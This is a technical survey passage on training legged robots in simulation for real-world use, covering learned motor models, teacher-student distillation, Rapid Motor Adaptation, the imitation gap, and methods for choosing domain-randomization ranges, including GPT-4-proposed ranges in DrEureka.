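Engineers had to get policies to work on real legs before they could deal with difficult ground. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. A motor drives each of its 12 joints through a spring, and the resulting torque depends on delays, friction and control software that are hard to describe with equations. The team spent more than a week tuning a conventional model of these motors. A policy trained with that model fell before completing a single step on the real robot, and so did one trained with ideal motors that respond instantly.

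The team then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its recent velocities and position errors (the differences between the commanded and actual angles). To collect data, they moved the robot's feet in waves of different sizes and speeds and pushed it around by hand. This produced over a million measurements in less than four minutes. On recordings of actual walking, the network's predictions were off by 0.97 newton metres on average, compared with 5.74 for the ideal model. The team then used the network in place of the motors in the simulator.

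They also randomized the robot's body, using 30 simulated versions with masses varied by up to 15% and joints and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 centimetres. All three policies were trained the same way, so this randomization evidently couldn't make up for a bad motor model. The team did not test whether widely randomizing the motors' delays would have been enough.

With the learned motor model, ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record, and got back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the robot got a drive with a spring three times stiffer. However, the robot walked only on flat ground.

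### Three uses of privileged information

Privileged information means facts that the simulator knows and the real robot cannot sense, such as exact friction. A policy that needs these facts as inputs is useless on the robot, so engineers use them only during training. There are three common ways to do this:

| Method | What receives the privileged information | What runs on the robot |
|---|---|---|
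| Asymmetric actor-critic | A value network, which predicts future reward | The policy, which never received it |
| Teacher-student distillation | A teacher policy | A student policy that learned to imitate the teacher |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | An encoder, which summarizes it for the policy | The policy and a network that estimates the summary |

The asymmetric actor-critic is the simplest of these. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy (the actor) together with a value network (the critic), which predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions tell the policy which actions to favour, and after training nobody needs the critic any more. It can therefore receive information that the robot will never have. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm this way, combined with visual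 randomization. The policy received camera images o, while the critic Q received the exact state s. The critic learned to reduce the error

$$\big(Q(s,a)-[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(o'))\,]\big)^2,$$

where r is the reward and s′ and o′ are the next state and image. The policy learned to choose actions π(o) for which Q(s, π(o)) is high. OpenAI later gave its robot hand a critic of this kind.

A critic that receives only the physical state can mislead a policy that has a memory. Suppose two identical robots stand on the same patch of ice, and only one has already detected slipping. That robot is less likely to fall, but the critic has to predict the same future for both because their physical states are the same. According to *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), the tests by Pinto and colleagues could not reveal such problems, because each image showed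 nearly the whole workspace. Giving the critic the policy's history as well as the state solves the problem.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains why the extra information speeds up learning. The privileged critic avoids the errors an ordinary critic makes when different situations look alike to the robot. The proof applies to linear critics, so it does not cover the deep networks used in robotics.

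### Learning from a teacher with perfect information

A critic only indirectly helps the policy learn what to do. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, wanted ANYmal to cross rough ground using proprioception alone, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning failed. A policy trained directly on a history of joint readings could neither walk on a slope nor get over a step, even in simulation. They therefore split the training into two stages:

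1. Train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning. Besides the readings that the real robot has, it receives the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and the force of any random push. One part of the network compresses this privileged information into a short vector $\bar l$, and the rest uses $\bar l$ and the ordinary readings to choose an action $\bar a$.
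2. Build a student policy that receives only what the real robot can measure, including a history of the last 100 joint and inertial readings, which cover two seconds.
3. Let the student walk in the simulator. For every situation it gets into, compute the teacher's vector and action.
4. Adjust the student to bring its own vector l and action a closer to the teacher's.

The student minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\big(\bar a(o_t,x_t)-a(o_t,H)\big)^2+\big(\bar l(o_t,x_t)-l(H)\big)^2,$$

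where $o_t$ stands for the ordinary readings, $x_t$ for the privileged information and H for the history. Because of the second term, the student has to work out from its past readings what the teacher knows about the ground. It does the walking itself in step 3, a technique known as DAgger, because a beginner stumbles into positions that a skilled teacher would never reach. If the student trained only on the teacher's walks, it wouldn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

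The training ground consisted of computer-generated hills, steps and stairs. Lee and colleagues measured how often the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second, and favoured terrain on which it did so between 50% and 90% of the time. Suppose it manages this 95% of the time on 8-centimetre steps, 70% on 14-centimetre steps and 20% on 20-centimetre steps. The program then makes more copies of the 14-centimetre setting and randomly shifts some to neighbouring values. As the robot improves, 14-centimetre steps become too easy and the program favours higher ones. A store of earlier terrains keeps the policy from forgetting them. Teacher policies trained on terrain drawn uniformly at random did worse, because many of the draws were too hard to learn anything from.

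In a forest, the real ANYmal averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud with the new controller, compared with 0.20 on both with an earlier one designed by engineers. It also used less energy relative to its weight and speed. The averages leave out the time lost when the robot fell, which happened often with the older controller and required a person to set it upright. With the new controller, it never fell in the forest. The new controller also drove two robots without a failure through four hour-long missions in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Indoors, the robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load, almost a quarter of its weight, although training had never included a load.

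These results are surprising because all the simulated ground was rigid. Training included no mud, snow or undergrowth, so the real world lay outside the set of training worlds, contrary to what the theory of domain randomization assumes. A likely explanation is that the student responds to joint sensor readings, which may be much the same when a foot catches in a bush as when it catches on a step. However, the field tests compare the new controller with a completely different one, so they can't show how much the randomized friction and pushes contributed.

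When a front foot hit a 16.8-centimetre step, the policy lifted it higher on the next swing, a reflex nobody had programmed. The left front foot rose 12.9 centimetres on flat ground and as much as 22.5 after such a collision. To explain the reflex, Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each past reading influenced the commanded height of the foot, and found that readings from the moment of the collision still had a strong influence during the next swing. This suggests that the policy used its memory of the collision. OpenAI's probes of its robot hand could show only that the memory contained information, not that the policy used it.

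Longer memories helped most with steps and pushes. When a simulated force pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, the robot strayed 35.5% less with a student policy that had two seconds of memory than with one that received only the latest reading. On smooth slopes, memory made little difference.

A robot that can't see has to find obstacles by bumping into them, so it walks cautiously. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that it will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

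### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, the student learns both the teacher's vector and its actions. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) kept the original policy and replaced only the vector. They used the A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms.

In the first phase of training, an encoder μ receives 17 true conditions $e_t$: the size and position of the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. It compresses them into a vector $z_t$ of eight numbers, and the policy π acts on that vector, the robot's current state $x_t$ and its previous action:

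$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t).$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps the robot walk. In the second phase, an adaptation module φ learns to estimate the same vector from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}),\qquad \text{minimizing}\ \ \|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2.$$

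During this phase, the robot walks using the module's own estimates, including the bad early ones, while the simulator supplies the correct vector for comparison. On the real robot, only π and φ run.

The simulated conditions, which are usually drawn once per episode, could also change during an episode. Each time step had a 0.4% chance of new values, or about one change every 2.5 seconds. This trained the module to detect changes.

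For example, Kumar and colleagues wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and had it walk onto an oily plastic sheet. Before the sheet, the estimate $\hat z$ suits a floor with normal grip. When a foot slides on the oil, the joints respond to commands differently than they would on a dry floor. These movements enter the half-second history, which the module uses to update the estimate ten times a second. The policy runs a hundred times a second and combines the new estimate with the robot's current posture, so it outputs different joint commands without any change to the network weights.

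In the crossing that the team recorded in detail, the robot began to slip after about two seconds. The team plotted two of the eight numbers in $\hat z$, and both changed visibly when the robot slipped. The rhythm of the steps then recovered, while the knee torque settled at a slightly higher level. Both numbers kept their new values as the robot continued across the oil. Across all runs, the robot crossed successfully 90% of the time.

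None of the eight numbers has to represent friction. A heavier load and weaker motors may have similar effects on the joints, which makes it hard to tell them apart, but if they call for the same response, the policy doesn't need to. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that estimated the physical conditions themselves, and it did worse. They compared the methods in simulation, with test conditions that varied slightly more widely than in training and changed more often:

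| Method | Success rate | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Plain randomization | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimating the physical conditions | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |

The policy performed almost as well with the estimated vector as with the true one. Testing the policy with the module switched off exaggerates the module's benefit, because the policy had learned to depend on a vector it no longer received. The comparison with plain randomization is fairer and shows a gain of 11 percentage points. But the plainly randomized policy didn't receive any history, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of privileged training. Kumar and colleagues say that a policy trained directly on the history walked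 unnaturally and performed poorly, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings.

To avoid damaging the hardware, they tested only two alternatives on the real robot, the manufacturer's controller and their own method with the module switched off. The method's advantage over plain randomization was therefore shown only in simulation. The A1 carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, although it had trained with at most 6. With the module switched off, it rarely fell but stopped moving under loads above 8 kilograms. Outdoors, the robot succeeded in every trial on sand and mud, in 80% of trials on pebbles and in 70% on the steps of a hiking trail, although it had never trained on stairs.

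### Adding vision

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a map of the heights around it, built from laser scans or depth images. Such maps are often wrong. Tall grass looks like a solid obstacle, a shiny floor can look like a trench, and snow may leave the map empty.

The team therefore randomized the map's errors as well as the physics. The teacher received exact heights. In 60% of the student's episodes the map had ordinary noise, in 30% it was shifted by large amounts, and in 10% the noise was so strong that the map was useless. The student also had a gate that controls how much of the map gets through:

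$$b'_t,\,h_{t+1}=\mathrm{RNN}(o^p_t,l^e_t,h_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\sigma\big(g_a(b'_t)\big),\qquad b_t=g_b(b'_t)+\alpha_t\odot l^e_t$$

A recurrent network (RNN) with memory h combines the body's own readings $o^p$ with map features $l^e$. The network $g_a$ and the function σ turn the result into numbers α between 0 and 1. Each map feature is multiplied by its α before it enters the final belief b, so a feature has little effect on b when its α is near 0. The student was trained to imitate the teacher and to reconstruct the true terrain from b.

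In one test, the robot approached a foam block that looked solid. Its internal estimate of the ground followed the map until a foot sank in, then dropped to the correct height. When someone covered the sensors, the robot hit the first stair, adjusted its steps and climbed the rest.

With vision, ANYmal reliably climbed steps of 30.5 centimetres, while the blind controller began to fail at 20. ANYmal also walked twice as fast with vision, at 1.2 metres per second. On a mountain in Switzerland, it completed a 2.2-kilometre hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people. It stopped only for new batteries and to have a shoe reattached. Miki and colleagues report no falls on the hike or in any other deployment, but the hike was not a deliberate search for conditions that would make the robot fall.

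The policy also learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. When the simulated stairs were built from a grid of heights, the faces that should have been vertical were slightly sloped. The policy came to rely on that slope and did badly on real stairs. Building the stairs from boxes solved the problem.

### Training in twenty minutes

The policy that hiked up the mountain took about 120 hours to train. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for uneven ground in less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and one for flat ground in less than four. They simulated 4,096 robots at once, which generated about 34 days of walking experience in those 20 minutes.

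Their terrain curriculum had levels, like a video game. Each robot started on an 8-metre square of slopes, stairs or obstacles. If it walked off the edge, its next square was harder, and if it covered less than half the distance it should have, the next one was easier. Robots that completed the hardest level went back to a random one. Unlike Lee and colleagues' curriculum, it needs no separate calculation to choose terrain.

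Adding robots did not always help, because with a fixed amount of data per update, each robot then contributes a shorter stretch of walking. The algorithm worked poorly with stretches of less than half a second, probably because the consequences of a step take time to appear.

Rudin and colleagues trained a policy in simulation in a single stage, without a teacher, using noisy height measurements, varied friction and random pushes. The robot could climb real stairs, but errors in the real height map made it less robust than in simulation, and the team limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second. They suggest adding teacher-student training to fix this. Their main contribution was faster training, which lets engineers test a change to the simulator or reward within minutes instead of days.

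### When a student cannot imitate its teacher

A serious weakness of distillation is that the student may never learn to gather information it lacks, because it imitates a teacher that has perfect information and never needs to.

Suppose snow hides a hole, with firm ground 10 centimetres either to its left or to its right. The teacher knows which side is firm and steps there, but the student sees the same snow in both cases. If both are equally common, stepping halfway between them gives the smallest average squared error, so the student steps into the hole. Prodding the snow first would work better, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

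Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove a general version for policies that give a probability to each action. If the student can observe only o = f(S) in situation S, then perfect imitation produces

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb E\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big],$$

the average of the teacher's choices over all situations that look the same to the student. They illustrate this with an agent in the middle of a corridor whose goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. Until the student can see an end, it goes left or right with equal probability at every step.

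If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead, it wanders for an average of 81 steps before it sees an end and needs an average of 91 to reach the goal. A policy that picks a direction and turns back if it was wrong needs an average of 19. The imitating student does far worse even though its memory and sensors are good enough for the better strategy.

*RAIL* (2026) measured the gap between teachers and students on simulated tasks. It found that more imitation, through DAgger, reduced the errors that come from unfamiliar situations but left the mismatch in information between teacher and student. On two of the tasks, a student trained by reinforcement learning alone did better than the students that had a teacher.

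Distillation probably works so well for walking because walking itself reveals most of what the robot needs to know. Each step tests the friction, and a slip affects the joints within a fraction of a second, so the student can usually recover the teacher's information without doing anything special. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, losing direct access to the true conditions lowered performance by less than 3 percentage points. Distillation's weakness should matter more when the robot has to act to find something out, because a teacher that knows the exact terrain has no reason to explore it. For example, Miki and colleagues note that their robot can't see past the edge of a narrow cliff, assumes that the ground continues, and may step off. They suggest that a future version could probe uncertain ground with a foot.

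Song, Rohatgi and Singh (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated walking tasks and found that the better choice depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. The teacher that performed best in the target environment was not always the best one to imitate, and adding noise to the teacher's motors during training could produce a better student.

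### Ways around the imitation gap

The most direct remedy is to continue training the student by reinforcement learning, so that it can discover useful behaviour that the teacher never showed. This often helps, but imitation can leave the student with a poor starting point. Weihs and colleagues give an example with four doors. The first opens with a fixed code and always gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points, and the good door changes from episode to episode. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. The student can't tell, so it imitates the teacher by picking one of the three at random, which loses two-thirds of a point on average. Its best strategy is to learn the code for the first door, but it has learned to avoid that door, and if the code is long, it will almost never find it by chance.

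Weihs and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of training separately for each situation:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[w(S)\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}(S)+(1-w(S))\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}(S)\big]$$

The weight w is close to 1 where the student's observations are enough to predict the teacher's action, and close to 0 where they aren't. To estimate w, the method trains an extra network to copy the teacher from the student's observations and measures how well the copy matches. The method outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of simulated navigation and coordination tasks, but the experiments did not include a walking robot.

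Another approach is to adapt the teacher to the student. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the two together and penalizes the teacher when the student can't match its actions. In the snow example, this would push the teacher to avoid the hole in a way that doesn't depend on knowing where it is. The drawback is a weaker teacher. In *RAIL*, which also adapts the teacher to the student, the students improved while the teachers got worse.

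*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) gives its teacher policy only quantities that the student could infer, while the critic receives everything, including exact heights under the feet. After distillation, the student is trained with reinforcement learning to switch between walking and other skills.

Researchers can also skip the teacher, as Rudin and colleagues did, or give the robot more sensors. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) adds a second depth camera that views the robot from outside, which helps where the robot's own camera can't see the terrain. This only works where someone can place the second camera.

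Distillation can fail even when the student has the information it needs, because small errors can add up and make it drift away from the teacher. *SOLO* (2026), which studies humanoids on long walks, argues that matching the teacher's action at each moment ignores where the student's next step will lead, so it also penalizes disagreement in the situation that follows. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), distillation failed when the student updated its vision networks and the networks that estimate the robot's dynamics at the same time. It worked once the dynamics networks stayed fixed as the teacher had learned them.

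### Legged robots in 2025 and 2026

Four-legged robots have since become faster and more versatile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a single policy that takes a real robot over stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches, using only its onboard sensors and computer. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues needed a separate policy for each skill. The newer robot briefly reached 6 metres per second during jumps down from a height, four times the 2019 record of ANYmal, a different robot.

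Efficiency has improved as well. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) simplified the reward and turned the robot's operating limits into explicit constraints. Compared with a policy trained on a conventional, more complicated reward, the resulting policy used 56% less energy per unit of weight and distance and broke the limits 96% less often, while crossing about the same terrain. The gain came from how the task was defined rather than from wider randomization. The policy transferred to a real robot without further training.

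Humanoids have less room for error because they balance on two feet, but engineers train them in much the same way. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), a Unitree G1 imitates people in AI-generated videos. A teacher with exact knowledge of the simulation learned to follow 8,123 recorded human motions under randomized friction, mass, motor strength and delay. A student then learned to do the same from the robot's own readings. The real G1 reproduced gestures from the generated videos without further training. The G1 that carried objects between two tables also learned from a teacher with privileged information. *MuGen* (2026), another humanoid project, reports that students often perform worse than their teachers because they lack this information. To reduce the loss, its student reuses a fixed library of skills that the teacher has learned.

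Most of these policies still control only one kind of robot. Rudin and colleagues trained walking policies for several models, including a two-legged one, but each needed its own training run. If the simulator also randomizes leg length and body weight, the policy must adapt to differences between robots as well. GenLoco in 2022 and ManyQuadrupeds in 2024 aimed for a single policy for many four-legged robots, and *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) extends this work to robots that can see the terrain.

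## How wide should the randomization be, and who sets it?

Engineers chose most of the ranges in these walking experiments by judgment and trial and error. A range that is too narrow may not cover the real robot. Making it too wide slows training, and the policy may do only moderately well in any simulated world because it has to work in so many.

### One puck, one friction value

Suppose a robot gets a single shot at a puck, which should stop after exactly 1 metre. A puck launched at speed v slides a distance of

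$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. On the real table μ is 0.3, so the right speed is 2.43 metres per second. In training, μ takes every value between a and b with equal probability, and the policy learns the one speed that makes the average squared miss as small as possible. With distances in metres, that speed satisfies

$$\frac{v^2}{2g}=\frac{\mathbb E[1/\mu]}{\mathbb E[1/\mu^2]}=\frac{ab\,\ln(b/a)}{b-a}.$$

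| Friction in training | Launch speed | Result on the real table |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 2.43 m/s | On target |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 2.40 m/s | 2 cm short |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.99 m/s | 33 cm short |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.65 m/s | 54 cm short |

The range from 0.1 to 0.5 still leads to an error of a third of a metre, even though the true value is exactly in the middle. The puck slides very far on slippery tables, so the policy hits softly to avoid huge overshoots. The range from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a larger error because it excludes the real table's value.

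A policy with memory and one practice shot could estimate the friction from that shot and hit the target on the second try, whatever the range. How much a wide range reduces performance therefore depends on how quickly the policy can identify the parameters of its current environment.

Wide ranges can also stop a policy from learning the task at all. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while varying only the cabinet's sideways position. The policy opened the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it only reached the handle. The arm's observations included the handle's position, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. A larger network or longer training might have helped, since the network was small and trained for only 200 rounds. More training can't help, however,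 when the sampled values make the task impossible. When the team varied a peg and the rope it hung from over wide ranges, many draws produced a peg too big for its hole or a rope too short to reach it.

### A four-legged robot that needed no randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained the four-legged robot Laikago to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics. The policies worked on the real robot straight away. The robot carried an extra 8 to 10 kilograms and tolerated 16 milliseconds of delay, although training had included neither.

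This was surprising because an earlier project had randomized the physics of the same robot model and still had to adapt its policies on the real machine. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joints used a lower gain, the factor that turns an error in joint angle into torque. Their gain was 40, compared with 220 in the earlier project. With a low gain, a commanded angle acts more like a commanded force, so a foot that touches the ground at the wrong moment does less harm. When they removed the velocity estimate or raised the gain to 160, the policies failed on the real robot, with or without randomization.

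Randomizing mass, inertia, gain and delay during training also slowed the trotting policies from 1.1 metres per second to 0.9. In the versions with the worse design choices, randomization raised the tolerable delay from 12 to 38 milliseconds in one case and from 17 to 41 in another. This was of no use on the real robot, whose delay was under 4 milliseconds. The randomized policies also seemed to cope less well with extra weight and sideways pushes.

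Another result in the same paper supports randomization. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay in the good design, by up to 20 milliseconds, the tolerable delay rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, in simulation and on the robot. They conclude that engineers should randomize only what matters and what they can't model well. That seems right, but the policies they tested had no memory, so they could handle variety only by being cautious. Xie and colleagues accept that a policy that adapts to difficult terrain needs randomized training.

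Other robots did need randomization, including OpenAI's hand. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance an upright pendulum. Varying its mass, inertia and motor response by 10% either way during training raised the average reward on 1,000 varied test episodes from 440 to 643. This is weaker evidence, because only the randomized policy had trained on the kind of variation used in the test. The Laikago and OpenAI results are compatible, since Laikago had a good model and a controller that tolerated errors, while OpenAI's simulation lacked the real hand's tendons and soft fingertips.

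### Fitting the ranges to the real robot

If engineers can run the real robot, they can use it to set the ranges. SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, alternates between training and measuring:

1. Choose a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters, narrow enough for the policy to learn.
2. Train a policy on it.
3. Run the policy a few times on the real robot and record the observations.
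4. Run the same policy in thousands of simulated worlds drawn from the distribution, and measure how far each simulated recording is from the real one.
5. Shift the distribution toward the worlds that match best, and go back to step 2.

Step 5 needs a limit, because the policy has only trained near the old distribution and may behave erratically far from it. If φ describes the old distribution and φ′ the new one, the update solves

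$$\min_{\phi'}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_{\phi'}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\phi'}\,\|\,p_\phi)\le\varepsilon,$$

where D is the distance between the recordings τ, and the KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed.

One task was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole. The real robot missed at first, but after two updates, each based on three real attempts, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. Another robot opened a real drawer in all 20 trials after one update. SimOpt doesn't require anyone to measure the rope or compute rewards in the real world, but it runs unfinished policies on real hardware. Much of the improvement may have come from correcting poor initial guesses rather than from finding a better width. In the drawer task, the average friction of the handle went from 0.001 to 2.13. The experiments don't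 include a policy trained on the corrected averages alone, which would have separated the two effects.

BayesSim (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) avoids the repeated trials. It records a policy running in many simulated worlds with known parameters, then trains a neural network to predict a probability distribution over those parameters from a recording. Given a recording of the same policy on the real robot, the network predicts the distribution from which to draw simulation parameters for training.

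Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, fit the distribution to recordings that may come from any source, including a person guiding the arm by hand:

1. Record movements on the real robot.
2. Guess an average and a spread for each parameter, and draw a set of simulated worlds.
3. For each recorded moment, put every simulated world into the recorded state and replay the next few recorded actions.
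4. Compute the mean $\bar s$ and covariance Σ of the simulated outcomes, and from these the probability of the real outcome s.
5. Adjust the averages and spreads to raise the total log-probability, and repeat from step 3 with new draws.
6. Train a policy on the final distribution.

Apart from a constant, the log-probability in step 4 is

$$-\tfrac12\Big[\log\det\Sigma+(s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)\Big].$$

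The first term penalizes unnecessary spread, and the second penalizes simulated outcomes that miss the real one. Suppose the best available averages still miss the real position of an object by about 2 centimetres. The best spread for the simulated outcomes under this formula is then also about 2 centimetres. A method that only minimizes the distance to the recordings would produce no spread, because spread adds distance. Engineers also have to decide how much of the mismatch is sensor noise, because the ranges become too wide if they allow for too little noise and shrink to single values if they allow for too much.

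The clearest test used a simulated one-legged hopper whose torso was 1 kilogram too light, an error that none of the methods could correct. DROPO compensated by shifting and widening the ranges for the other three body parts. Its policies did almost as well in the correct simulator as a policy trained there. DROID, an older distance-minimizing method, returned single values and did much worse. BayesSim produced very wide ranges, and its policies hopped more slowly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to BayesSim, because Tiboni and colleagues had to replay fixed actions instead of using the policy it normally requires.

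When a real robot arm shot a hockey puck at a target, DROPO and DROID performed equally well, and both clearly beat uniform ranges. The spread that DROPO found was close to zero. As in the friction example, the arm got one shot and no feedback, so the policy could not correct itself and gained little from training on varied physics.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, when randomization is fitted to recordings, the averages of the randomized parameters approach the true values and the spread shrinks to zero as the data grow. The proof assumes that one setting of the simulator reproduces the real world and that the recordings distinguish it from all others. The second assumption fails if, for example, an object never moves, because the recordings then contain no information about its friction. Under these assumptions, fitted randomization eventually turns into system identification, so the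 guarantee applies where randomization is least needed. The hopper with the wrong torso violates the assumptions, and there the remaining spread seems to have been useful.

### Widening the ranges without real data

OpenAI's ADR spends half of all training episodes testing the policy at the edges of its ranges. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, avoid these extra tests with a method called DORAEMON. It makes the training distribution $\nu_\phi$ as spread out as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough:

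$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathcal H(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{success})\ge\alpha.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the entropy, a measure of spread, and engineers define what counts as success. They set the required success rate α to 50% in all their experiments. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw worlds from the current distribution, run the policy in them, and note which attempts succeed.
2. Update the policy from the same attempts.
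3. Estimate the success rate under wider distributions by giving each attempt more or less weight.
4. Move to the most spread-out distribution nearby that keeps the estimate above α. If the policy already fails too often, move to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate instead.

For example, suppose half of the current draws have low friction, where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and half have high friction, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Its overall success rate is 70%. If a new distribution drew high friction 70% of the time, we could estimate the policy's success rate as 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62% without running more simulations.

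A limit on failures also stops the distribution from widening indefinitely into environments where no policy can succeed. In one demonstration, a cart has to balance on a slope of unknown steepness. If the motor's maximum force is half the cart's weight, the cart can't balance on slopes above 30 degrees. With slopes drawn evenly up to 60 degrees, even a perfect policy would fail half the time, so the distribution would stop widening around there. In the experiment, the policies learned to handle the whole feasible range for every value of α that the team tried.

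The team then had a real arm push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 centimetres of a target. This task had 17 randomized parameters. The table compares success across the full range of simulated worlds with success in 30 real attempts. LSDR is an older method that adjusts the training distribution to maximize average performance over a fixed range.

| Training | Simulation | Real arm |
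|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Full range from the start | 0% | 0% |
| ADR | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Training on the full range from the start was worse than no randomization. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real arm was only 18 successes to 14, which could easily be chance. ADR may have needed more time, since Tiboni and colleagues attribute its low score to how slowly its ranges grew.

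Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, gave the job to a language model, GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 writes reward functions that include safety terms. The program trains a policy on each, reports the scores back for improvement, and keeps the best.
2. The program changes one physical parameter at a time and notes the lowest and highest values at which this policy still works.
3. GPT-4 receives these feasible ranges, decides which parameters to vary, and proposes a narrower range for each.
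4. The program trains a new policy on each of 16 proposals.

GPT-4's output included reasons for its choices. For example, it kept the bounciness of surfaces low because the task didn't involve bouncing. The team tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. All the policies in the table used the same GPT-4 reward.

| Randomization | Average real speed |
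|---|---|
| None | 1.21 m/s |
| Ranges chosen by people | 1.35 m/s |
| Full feasible ranges | 1.43 m/s |
| Random choices within the feasible ranges | 0.98 m/s |
| GPT-4 without the feasible ranges | 0.09 m/s |
| GPT-4 with the feasible ranges | 1.66 m/s |

A policy whose reward and ranges were both designed by people averaged a speed of 1.32. The robot walked without any randomization, as Laikago did, but well-chosen ranges made it faster. GPT-4's physical knowledge was of little use without the feasible ranges, and 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so violently that the team scored them as zero. Speeds varied by up to 0.45 between runs, so the lead over the full feasible ranges is suggestive at best. Simulation can't show which of the 16 proposals is best, because each policy trains on its own distribution, so someone has to try them on the robot.

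Ma and colleagues also had the robot balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator couldn't model the ball's softness and bounce. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where it was loosely strapped for safety, and for over four minutes outdoors.

### Pessimism about safety

Under all of these methods, a policy can perform well on average and still be dangerous in some worlds. For example, a policy that collides five times per episode in two out of 100 worlds and never in the other 98 satisfies a safety rule that allows an average of 0.1 collisions per episode.

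SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization), published by As and colleagues in 2025, makes the safety rule pessimistic and leaves the reward unchanged. It compares what differently randomized simulators predict after the same action, and adds a penalty to the safety cost where the predictions differ. On dry floor the predictions nearly coincide, so the penalty is small. On a slippery patch beside a wall they diverge, so the policy learns to keep its distance there but can still move fast elsewhere. If the penalty is large enough to cover the simulator's real error, a policy that respects the safety limit in simulation also respects it in reality. The penalty must also cover any error that all the simulators share, even though such an error doesn't make their predictions differ. As and colleagues report safe transfer with good performance on two real robots.

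### Correcting the simulator itself

No choice of friction and mass makes a rigid simulated arm bend. Engineers can instead correct the simulator with a residual model learned from real recordings, as the DexNDM project did for a robot hand. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two kinds. One corrects the simulator's output, and the other changes the action before the simulator receives it:

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+r(s_t,a_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\,a_t+\delta(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

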